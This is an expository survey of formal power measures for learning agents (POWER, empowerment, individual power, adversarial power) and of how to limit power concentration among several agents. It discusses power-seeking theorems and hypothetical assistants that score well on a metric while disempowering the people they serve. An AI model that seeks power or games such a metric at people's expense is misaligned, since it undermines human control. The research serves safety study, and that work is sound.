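# Measuring and balancing power among several learning agents

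## Power for one agent, and what changes when there are several

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Power here has roughly its ordinary meaning, the ability to bring about a wide range of results, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it since the mid-2000s. They designed the best-known measures for a single agent in an environment that does not learn. When several agents learn side by side, what each can achieve depends on how the others behave, so the single-agent formulas have no definite value until that behaviour is specified.

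### One agent in a fixed environment

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward. The environment's current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from it.

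Optimal value depends on the reward function, that is, on what the agent happens to want. A state can be excellent for one goal and useless for another. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, removed this dependence by averaging over many possible reward functions. They call the result POWER, in capitals to mark the formal quantity:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

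Here R is a random reward function from a distribution that the analyst chooses, V(s) is the optimal value of state s under R, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over draws of R. R(s) is subtracted because the agent has no control over its current state. The discount weights on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by that sum, so POWER is an average per step in the same units as reward.

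For example, an agent might be in a room with k exits and have to leave through one of them at its next step. Each exit leads to a state where the agent stays forever and collects the same reward at every step. The rewards behind the exits are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. The scaling in the formula cancels the discounting, so the scaled value of taking an exit is the reward behind it. The best policy takes the exit with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of k uniform draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so the expected maximum is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one exit, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

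The agent learns the rewards before it chooses. If it had to choose blind, its expected reward would be 1/2 however many exits it had. Extra options therefore raise POWER only if the agent can use them, and the definition assumes that it uses them perfectly. Turner and colleagues note that this assumption can give odd results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win. For such cases they offer a variant that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. With five exits, an agent that acts at random then has a POWER of 1/2, one that has discovered three of them has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. A learning agent's POWER, measured this way, can therefore rise while the room stays the same.

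POWER also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards staying in one particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER in the environment. Turner and colleagues therefore state their main theorems for "most" distributions, meaning at least half of those produced by shuffling which states receive which rewards. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

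How much this implies about real agents is in dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that artificial agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. That argument is about what agents will do, so it does not undermine POWER as a measure of an agent's position. Turner and colleagues also distinguish POWER from what agents tend to do. In one of their small environments, moving north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is the optimal move with probability 2/3.

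### Empowerment

The older measure, empowerment, does not depend on reward. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it using communication theory. The agent's action A is the message, and the later state S′, as measured by the agent's sensors, is the received signal. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all probability distributions over actions, which is called the channel capacity.

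In a deterministic world, each action has only one outcome, so the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For the room with k noiseless exits, empowerment is log₂ k.

| Exits | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 3.32 |

Both columns rise with each extra exit, but by less each time. An agent with a single exit has zero empowerment, while its POWER is 1/2 because the one place it can go is on average moderately good. As exits are added, POWER can never exceed 1 here, whereas empowerment grows without limit. Noise also affects the two measures differently. If an agent with two exits goes through the wrong one a tenth of the time, its POWER drops from 0.67 to 0.63 and its empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53. Comparing the power of two agents, or setting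 a ceiling on it, will therefore give different results depending on the measure, even in a case this simple.

With noise, or over several steps, the count of reachable states becomes an effective number, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes it. The paper computes this number for a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid, with a 20% chance of a random move. The taxi has six actions, so there are 216 possible three-action sequences. In the states plotted, these led to between about 5 and 16 effectively distinct outcomes. The score was low in the corners and high in the centre, and it rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi could also pick the passenger up.

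Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because the analyst has to choose how many steps ahead to look. They construct a state whose empowerment flips between two values depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Salge and colleagues' definition takes the maximum over everything the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls this potential empowerment, a property of a state, and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, a property of a particular set of policies. Several applied papers compute effective empowerment from the agent's actual behaviour because it is easier to estimate. An agent that always leaves by the same door has zero effective empowerment, regardless of how many doors it could use.

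### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. In each state, all the agents act at once, and their combined actions, called the joint action, determine the next state and each agent's reward. The agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team, or they may conflict partly or completely. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces the model to Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games and to Littman, who made it a framework for learning agents in 1994.

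An agent's co-players are the other agents. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible for an agent, given its co-players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a two-player game that shows both ideas and something an equilibrium leaves out. Each player picks X, Y or Z. Y always earns 2, Z always earns nothing, and X earns 3 unless the other player picks Z, in which case it earns nothing. Nobody has a reason to play Z, and X is the best response to X or Y, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play X. Each then earns 3, but would lose all of it if the other played Z by mistake or out of malice. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain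 by changing its own policy, but there is no limit on how much it could lose if another agent changed theirs.

The formula for POWER contains V(s), the best return available from a state, which presupposes fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In a Markov game, those probabilities depend on the co-players. If the co-players' policies are held constant, the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the remaining agent, whose POWER and empowerment again have definite values. But those values depend on which policies the co-players are given, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. If the co-players are learning, their policies change during training, partly because of what the agent does. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies* treats it as one of two fundamental difficulties in multi-agent learning.

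Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents optimising far into the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they had no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Li and Dennis observed that AI research had formalised power only for a single agent, and chose a simpler quantity as a practical start. More recently, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, found that their single-agent calculation of empowerment does not carry over directly to interacting agents, and had to rebuild it.

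### Why limit concentration in a team

Li and Dennis argue for limiting power even in teams whose members all have the same reward. Their example is a group of agents that turns raw material into a product through a series of steps. Each agent can do the whole job, or they can form an assembly line, which is faster because each specialises. On the line, however, every agent is a single point of failure. Output stops if one breaks down, if an attacker takes it over, or if its incentives change and it begins to pursue something else. People usually study these as separate problems with separate remedies, but Li and Dennis argue that in all three the damage comes from a member departing from its expected policy. A team that limits the damage any one departure can do therefore has some protection whatever the cause. This protection means giving up some of the assembly line's efficiency, and how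 much to give up depends on how likely and how harmful a departure is. The argument is about robustness. Li and Dennis expressly make no claim about how power ought to be distributed, so a case for limiting it for the sake of fairness or human control needs further premises.

### Four choices

Limiting power among several agents first requires a way to measure it. The measure must specify what counts as power, what the other agents are assumed to do, how to divide effects that agents produce jointly, and whether the other agents' learning counts. In a single-agent formula, these questions either could be left open or did not arise.

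Researchers disagree about how to define power even for one agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from the idea that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and finds more than one way to make this precise. The simplest is inclusion, where one position confers at least as much power as another if it offers everything the other offers. This criterion is hard to dispute, but it ranks very few pairs of positions, since most offer something the other lacks. POWER and empowerment give every position a number, but they require someone to choose a distribution over rewards or a time horizon. With several agents, there is also a distinction between the ability to achieve things and the ability to affect another agent. Li and Dennis's one-step adversarial power measures the ability to affect another agent,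 as the loss a co-player could inflict on an agent by choosing the action most harmful to that agent for one step. Heitzig and Potham's individual power, from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), measures the ability to achieve things, expressing in bits how many possible goals an agent could attain and how reliably.

Assumptions about how the other agents behave can change the result as much as the definition of power does. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that learns to help one person while a bystander shares the space, and it holds both people's policies fixed. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions as interference on an agent's channel, and solve for a Nash equilibrium in which every agent maximises its own empowerment. Li and Dennis let one co-player turn hostile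 for a single step while the others act as before. Each assumption suits some purpose, but a figure for an agent's power means little unless the assumption behind it is stated.

With several agents, we must also decide how to credit joint effects. Suppose a door opens only if two agents push it together, so either can keep it shut. We could credit each agent with the whole effect, half of it, or none, and the total power in the system depends on that choice. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses marginal contributions, crediting an agent's action with the certainty it adds to other players' decisions. This rule is workable for one kind of effect, but it does not determine who holds the power over the door.

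Learning is the hardest of the four to accommodate and the easiest to leave out. Yang and colleagues say their bystander does not adapt to the assistant over repeated encounters, though a real person might. *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) includes learning by folding the agents' learning parameters into an enlarged state, so that the environment and all the learners form a single random process. A change in what a co-player has learned is then a change of state, and an agent's influence over it could in principle count towards its power. The enlarged state is also vastly bigger than the original. A measure that holds policies fixed avoids the extra computation, but it leaves out influence over learning. An agent with almost no influence on a co-player's reward today may still have a great deal of influence over how that co-player behaves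 after another thousand updates.

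## Choosing what counts as power

Power can mean influence over what happens, the ability to get what one wants, or control over somebody else. Each meaning has its own formula, and the formulas can rank the same situations in opposite orders. A limit restricts only the kind of power that its formula measures, so designers need to choose the formula before they decide how strict the limit should be.

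### Influence on future states

Empowerment measures influence. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) defines it over n steps as

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here the A terms are the agent's next n actions, and S is what its sensors register after the last of them.

The best argument for empowerment is that measuring it requires little information. The analyst must know how actions affect later states, but needs no reward function, list of goals or estimate of the agent's competence. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as combining controllability and observability, since an effect counts only if the agent can also perceive it. In principle, the formula applies in any space that has a probability measure.

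Taking the maximum also keeps redundant actions from lowering the measure. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chose uniformly at random, the mutual information between its action and the resulting state would be only 0.08 bits, because it would pick the last action just 1% of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the best distribution gives that action half the probability.

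The calculation has to take the current state into account. Suppose an agent can flip a lamp's switch or leave it alone. If the lamp starts on, the two actions have different results and empowerment is 1 bit. If the analyst instead averages over starting states, with on and off equally likely, either action leaves the lamp on half the time and empowerment is zero. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* calls the averaged version context-free empowerment and notes that it ignores how an action's influence varies between states.

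Even a measure of power that doesn't depend on goals requires someone to decide what is relevant. In Shah and colleagues' formulation, a "sensor" selects which components of the future state count, and influence over anything else adds nothing to the measure.

### Ability to attain goals

Individual power starts from a list of goals that a person might have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, treat each goal as a set of states. A person's capability for goal g from state s, written C(s, g), is 1 if s already belongs to g and 0 if the game has ended elsewhere. Otherwise

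C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The expectation uses a model of how the person would act with each goal, which can include the person's mistakes and false beliefs. The formula does not depend on which goal the person actually has.

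Heitzig and Potham derive both formulas from axioms. They require, among other things, that capability depend only on the probabilities of different trajectories, that it be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that its current value depend only on the distribution of its values one step later. More than one formula meets these conditions, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest and call that a pragmatic choice.

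The axioms for combining goals do more of the work:

| Axioms | What they require | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, monotonicity, independence, unreachable-goal invariance | Labels on goals do not matter; more capability means more power; goals with equal capability in two states do not affect how the states compare; adding an impossible goal changes nothing | Power depends on a sum of one function applied to each capability |
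| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The function curves upwards |
| Delay invariance | Discounting every capability equally leaves rankings unchanged | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Composition additivity | Power in two unconnected games adds up | A logarithm of the sum |

Reliability preference is the most open to dispute. Suppose one person is certain to attain one goal and cannot attain another, while a second person has an even chance at whichever of the two they choose. At ζ = 1 both have 0 bits of power, but at ζ = 2 the first still has 0 and the second has −1. An assistant that maximised this measure could therefore score higher by giving up on a person's harder goal to make the easier one certain, and not everyone would call that an increase in the person's power.

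Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. If a person can guarantee any of k outcomes, they have log₂ k bits of power. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This symmetry is a reason to adopt ζ = 2 as a convention, but someone with different intuitions about reliability could choose another value.

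Individual power's main advantage over empowerment is that it counts influence only where it serves a possible goal, and only as far as the person can use it. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a person choosing from a menu of k options who picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, individual power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options. With 100 options, the person makes the intended choice only 17% of the time and individual power falls to 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises from 4.2 bits at 19 options to 6.6 at 100.

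The measured power depends on how the analyst lists the goals. A person who can have tea in either a red or a blue mug has 1 bit of power if those are separate goals, but none if the only goal is "tea". Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every state of the model a goal. That removes the separate list, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Heitzig and Potham also leave open how one person can affect another's power.

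### Influence on another agent's reward

Li and Dennis's one-step adversarial power is about exactly that kind of relation between two agents. In slightly simplified notation, co-player j's power over agent i in state s is

power(i, j | s, π) = Uᵢ(s, π) − min Uᵢ(s, aⱼ, π)

The first term is i's expected return if everyone follows their usual policies π. In the second, j takes some action aⱼ now and everyone, including j, then follows π. The minimum is over j's available actions. Randomising would not let j do more damage, because no mix of actions is worse for i than the single worst action.

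This measure shows who has power over whom, and it is in the same units as reward, so a designer can weigh it directly against performance. If the set of actions is small, the designer can compute it by trying each action in a simulator. It also reflects how much is at stake, unlike a measure in bits such as empowerment. A co-player who controls a switch with two settings has 1 bit of empowerment whether the switch powers a night light or the electricity everyone else needs for their work.

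Li and Dennis use a small game to show what the definition leaves out. Player 1 chooses X, Y or Z and receives 3, 2 or 1. Player 2 chooses from the same letters and receives −10, −9 or −8, whatever player 1 does. Li and Dennis present this as a case where all of player 1's actions are equally bad for player 2. Player 1 may still affect player 2, in the sense that player 2 would be better off without it, but player 1's choice doesn't change how much player 2 loses, so its power over player 2 is zero. Li and Dennis compare this problem to the difficulty of defining blame.

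That result depends on which actions player 1 has. Suppose player 2 always plays Z, and we add a harmless action for player 1 that leaves player 2 with 0. If player 1 usually takes the harmless action, its power over player 2 is 8, the loss it could inflict by switching. If it usually takes one of the harmful actions, its power is still zero, because the formula subtracts the worst outcome from the usual one, and here they are the same. One-step adversarial power measures how much worse a co-player could make an agent's outcome, so a co-player that is already doing its worst has none, and the ability to give help that it currently withholds does not count.

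This is a reasonable baseline for Li and Dennis's purpose, which is to protect a team when a member departs from its expected policy. The gap between the best and worst that the co-player could do would be more informative about whether one agent already dominates another.

### Three control panels

A drinks machine example shows how far the measures can diverge. A user wants either tea or coffee, can press one button once, and earns a reward of 1 for getting the drink they want. An assistant controls how the panel works. The first possible panel has eight buttons that set a light to eight different colours and serve no drinks. The second has two buttons that serve tea and coffee as labelled. The third has the same two buttons with the wires crossed, so each serves the other drink, and the user does not know this.

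| Panel | User's empowerment (bits) | User's individual power (bits) | Assistant's one-step power over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight light buttons | 3 | −∞ | 0 |
| Two working buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two crossed buttons | 1 | −∞ | 0 |

Empowerment is highest for the panel that cannot serve a drink and equal for the working and crossed panels. Individual power separates the useful panel from the useless ones. It is minus infinity where no goal is attainable, because the sum inside the logarithm is zero. Heitzig and Potham avoid such values by requiring every state to belong to some goal. If we add the goal "no drink served", which already holds at the start, the column becomes 0, 1.58 and 0 bits, in the same order.

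Individual power also depends on what the user believes. If the user discovers the crossed wires, they can press the other button, and their individual power returns to its value for the working panel, even though the wiring has not changed.

The last column reflects the baseline problem. The assistant could deprive the user of the right drink only on the working panel, because on the others the user never gets it. An auditor who used only one-step adversarial power would conclude that the assistant has the most power over the user it serves best.

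### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the first two columns are nevertheless connected. The link is goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who did not know the goal would learn about it by watching what happened. In their model, a person and a robot act together in a Markov game for a fixed number of steps, and the robot does not know the person's goal. They show that

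B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information measures how much information flows from the person's actual actions to later states, leaving out the influence of states on actions. It cannot exceed empowerment, which is the maximum of the same quantity over all the ways the person could behave. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

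At the other end, B is a lower bound calculated from individual power. Suppose the observer guesses that the person's goal was whichever one the trajectory satisfied. The more reliably the person attains their goals, the more often this guess is right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate into an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. This step assumes that all goals on the list are equally likely and that no trajectory satisfies two of them. B rises with individual power but does not equal it. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice where every outcome is a goal, the person is fully rational and ζ = 1.

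The chain of inequalities sets an upper limit on what an agent can achieve. If its empowerment is tiny, it cannot attain goals much more often than chance. With two equally likely goals and 0.1 bits of empowerment, its average success rate is at most about 68%, compared with 50% by chance. The chain cannot be used to guarantee that a person keeps a certain amount of power, because an agent can have high empowerment and still attain none of its goals.

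Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example of this with three time steps and four goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. Under one robot policy, the doors stay shut, but the person can flip any of seven switches or wait. That gives eight distinguishable moves per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps, but goal revelation is zero and the person cannot reach any goal. Under another policy, the switches are frozen and the doors work. The person can enter one of four rooms at any of three times, or never, which makes 13 possible trajectories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. Goal revelation is 2 bits, the most that four equally likely goals allow, and every goal is attainable. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first policy. The gap between the two scores grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

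High goal revelation does not guarantee success either. In another of their examples, a working interface delivers the intended one of two goals 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor B is 0.531. If the two outcomes are swapped, an observer can still infer the person's goal equally well from the result, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds and B falls to zero. The same applies to the crossed drinks machine, where coffee in the cup reliably indicates that the customer wanted tea.

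These are constructed cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations in random one-step environments. Each state offered eight actions and five outcomes, every outcome was a goal, and the simulated person always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The researchers generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each, drawing each action's outcome probabilities uniformly at random from all possible distributions. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, empowerment 0.585, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Most of the information missing from trajectories was lost to noise, and a small part was lost because some pairs of goals shared the same best action.

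The scores' rankings of states matched only partly. For a random pair of states in the same environment, empowerment and the floor gave the same order about 79% of the time (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.581). The figure is the same for empowerment and individual power, because the floor rises with individual power. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest empowerment in 57.8% of environments, and the highest floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, because a random pick from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Agreement was weaker in larger environments. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

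The design favours agreement because it contains no irrelevant switches or crossed wires, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. A real system with either could show much less agreement. The paper also discloses that Anthropic's language model Claude carried out the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction, and that other instances of the model checked the work. The proofs are short and use standard inequalities, and a reader can check the small examples by hand.

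### How far ahead to look

All of these measures also require a time horizon, and a short one can miss a serious threat. Suppose a co-player runs a pump that another agent depends on. One wrong setting triggers a warning, which the next correct setting clears. Two wrong settings in a row destroy the pump and reduce the other agent's future reward by 100. Under its usual policy, the co-player always chooses the correct setting.

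While the pump is running normally, the co-player's one-step adversarial power is zero. The co-player can choose a wrong setting now, but under the definition it then returns to its usual policy, which clears the warning. If it could deviate for two steps, its power would be 100. Its one-step power would also be 100 in the warning state, but normal operation never reaches that state.

Whether this matters depends on the cause of the deviation. If the co-player makes independent errors 1% of the time, the chance of two in a row at any given point is one in 10,000, and a one-step measure is a fair guide to most of the risk. But an attacker who controls the co-player can choose the wrong setting twice. Li and Dennis leave deviations over several steps to future work.

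The extension is to let the co-player deviate for k steps, hold the other policies fixed, and find the behaviour that most reduces the other agent's return. In a small environment this is an ordinary planning problem. The largest possible reduction can only grow with k, and over a long enough period almost any member of a team may be able to ruin the result. The measure then does little to identify who is especially dangerous. One sensible choice for k is the time it would take the others to notice a deviation and respond.

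Empowerment has a different problem with long horizons. The co-player at the pump has 1 bit of empowerment over one step and 1.58 bits over two. The increase reflects the extra possible state but not the damage. Over longer horizons, irrelevant influence can outweigh everything else. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example with the switches and rooms, extending the horizon from three steps to ten raises the empowerment from the useless switches from 9 bits to 30. The empowerment from the working doors rises only from 3.70 bits to 5.36, and the person's choice among four goals stays at 2 bits.

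In individual power, the discount factor γ sets the time horizon. Destroying the pump takes two steps, so if it were one of the co-player's possible goals, the co-player's capability for that goal would be γ². That is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 but 0.01 at γ = 0.1, so a heavily discounted measure would give almost no weight to the threat.

### Why some positions cannot be ranked

A better formula may not settle these disagreements. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can ensure that an agent with unknown goals is always at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that the distribution over its possible goals favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences.

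The proof compares two positions, each with n possible outcomes. In one, the agent can eliminate any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/(n + 2), leaving each of the others at 1/(n + 2).

With ten outcomes, an agent that is easy to please might value nine at 1 and one at 0. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives 0.92. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 0.11 from eliminating a bad outcome and 0.25 from boosting the good one. Most agents will therefore choose to eliminate if most are easy to please, and to boost if most are hard to please. Neither position can be ranked above the other without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

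The measures described so far do assign both positions a number, and they disagree about which is higher. Here individual power uses ζ = 2 and no discounting:

| Measure | Eliminate one of ten | Boost one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.152 | 0.133 |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| Individual power, if each goal is to bring about one outcome (bits) | −3.02 | −0.68 |
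| Individual power, if each goal is to avoid one outcome (bits) | 3.32 | 3.07 |

Changing the listed goals from outcomes to seek to outcomes to avoid reverses the ranking under individual power, even though the agent's options are the same. Such measures can still be useful despite Tarsney's result, but their rankings of positions like these depend on assumptions about goals. An analyst comparing two agents should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same when the goal list or the reward distribution changes.

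Comparisons by inclusion still hold, because an agent can do no worse in a position that offers everything another position does. Tarsney also makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would value such power highly, and POWER, empowerment and individual power all approach their maximum when an agent has it. The measures are therefore more reliable for detecting extreme concentration of power than for comparing agents in the middle of the range, where each can do things the others cannot.

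More than one agent can have absolute power at the same time. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion. Each friend has absolute power because, given how the others would behave, they can bring about any order with certainty. This power depends on the others giving way, so if two friends insisted on different toppings, they could not both get their way.

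## Deciding what the other agents are assumed to do

An agent's POWER can depend on what its co-players do, just as the friends' power over the pizza depended on the others giving way. In the room with three exits, an agent on its own has a POWER of 3/4. Suppose a co-player can close one exit before the agent chooses. If the co-player closes none, POWER is still 3/4. If it closes one at random, the agent takes the better of the remaining two and POWER falls to 2/3. If it knows the agent's goal and closes the best exit, the agent gets the second-highest of three uniform draws, which averages 1/2.

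A co-player can do this much damage without intending to. Suppose it leaves first through its favorite exit, which then locks. If its preferences are unrelated to the agent's, the agent loses a random exit and has a POWER of 2/3. If the two agents value the exits identically, the co-player takes the agent's favorite, and POWER is 1/2, as low as a saboteur could make it. If their preferences are exactly opposed, the co-player takes the agent's least favorite, and POWER stays at 3/4.

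The agent's POWER also depends on what it can see. The figure of 2/3 for random closing applies when the agent knows which exit is shut before it chooses. If it must choose first, and gets nothing when its chosen exit is shut, its best policy is still to head for the best exit. That exit is open two times in three, so the agent's POWER is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Empowerment is less sensitive to the co-player's motives. For an agent that can see which exits are open, empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit when any one of them closes, whether or not the agent wanted to use that exit.

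### Four assumptions

The simplest assumption is that the co-players will keep their current policies. An analyst with access to the agents can run those policies in a simulator, and the result describes the system as it is today. But the result may be out of date after the next training update, and it holds only while the co-players' present goodwill lasts. For example, the agent's POWER stays at 3/4 when a co-player could close the best exit but never does.

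Alternatively, the analyst can assume the worst case, in which the co-players do whatever hurts the agent most. This gives a guarantee that holds however the co-players change. In the exits example, the guarantee is 1/2 if the co-player can learn the agent's goal before acting, and 2/3 if it can't, because it then has no way to tell the exits apart. So even a worst-case analysis has to assume something about what the co-players know. The main drawback is that this approach is pessimistic. In most systems of any size, the other agents could ruin any single agent if they all tried, so worst-case figures tend to be low for everyone and are little help in judging who is better placed. Li and Dennis's one-step adversarial power is a compromise between assuming the worst case and assuming the co-players' current policies.

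A third option is to assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The analyst needs no record of how the agents have behaved, so this assumption can apply to an untrained system. But the analyst must know every agent's reward function, and agents in training may never settle at an equilibrium. A game can also have several equilibria that give different measurements of power.

The remaining option is a model of behaviour, which assigns a probability to each thing the co-players might do. If, judging by past records, the co-player leaves every exit open half the time, closes one at random 30% of the time and closes the best one 20% of the time, the agent's POWER is 0.675. A model can include mistakes and habits, as Heitzig and Potham's does for the people in their games. The result is only as accurate as the model, and because it is an average it can hide a serious risk, such as the one-in-five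 chance in this example that the agent's POWER is only 1/2.

Someone who needs a guarantee should assume worst-case behavior from the other agents. The agents' current policies are more informative for deciding which of them to retrain.

### Forcing an outcome and having a reply

Game theorists have long distinguished between making something happen whatever others do and being able to make it happen once their choices are known. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, called the two abilities α-effectiveness and β-effectiveness and showed that they differ. Both are about reaching some set of outcomes X, and they differ in the order of two phrases:

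- α: there is a policy that leads to X for every policy the others might choose.
- β: for every policy the others might choose, there is a policy that leads to X.

An agent that can force an outcome also has a reply that produces it, but an agent with such a reply can't always force the outcome. In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Each player has a winning reply to anything the other might do, but neither can force a win. Both therefore have complete power over the result if power is judged by replies, and none if it is judged by what they can force.

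The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives an example from politics. Under the Treaty of Rome, the European Economic Community's Council could adopt a proposal from the Commission with 12 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Suppose the six countries are voting on how many millions to spend on protecting their borders. No country can force or rule out any sum by itself. But if France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg vote for 5 million, Germany for 1 million and Italy for 10 million, the 5 million has nine votes. Given how the others have voted, Italy can determine the result, because the 5 million would pass if it switched.

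Two agents cannot both have the power to force incompatible results. If one can force an outcome in the set X and another can force one in the set Y, then X and Y must share an outcome, because both agents could use their power at once. Two agents can, however, both have winning replies for incompatible results. Forcing is therefore the safer basis for deciding who controls something, but it can leave nobody in control, as in matching pennies.

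Even a full list of what each player can force may omit something important. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, in *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, compare two games that can be put in everyday terms. In one, Ann decides whether she and Eve stay in or go out, and if they go out, Eve chooses between a film and a play. In the other, Eve first proposes the film or the play, and Ann then accepts or insists on staying in. In both games, Ann can force a night in or a night out, and Eve can rule out the film or rule out the play but can't prevent a night in.

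The players can thus force the same things in each game. But when Eve proposes first, Ann can adopt the policy of accepting the film and refusing the play, which leaves Eve a choice between the film and a night in. When Ann decides first, none of her policies leaves exactly those two outcomes open. Van Benthem and colleagues define a player's basic powers to capture this difference. A basic power is the exact set of outcomes that could still occur once the player has fixed a policy and the others are free to act. This is useful to someone trying to limit the concentration of power, because it describes the choices that one agent's policy leaves to everyone else.

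### POWER in a game with several players

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, extended POWER to several players by fixing everyone's policies. The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player privately learns its type before acting. The type determines what the player wants, and everyone knows the probabilities from which the types come. The players then act once, all at the same time. If σ is the full set of policies, player i's POWER is

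POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

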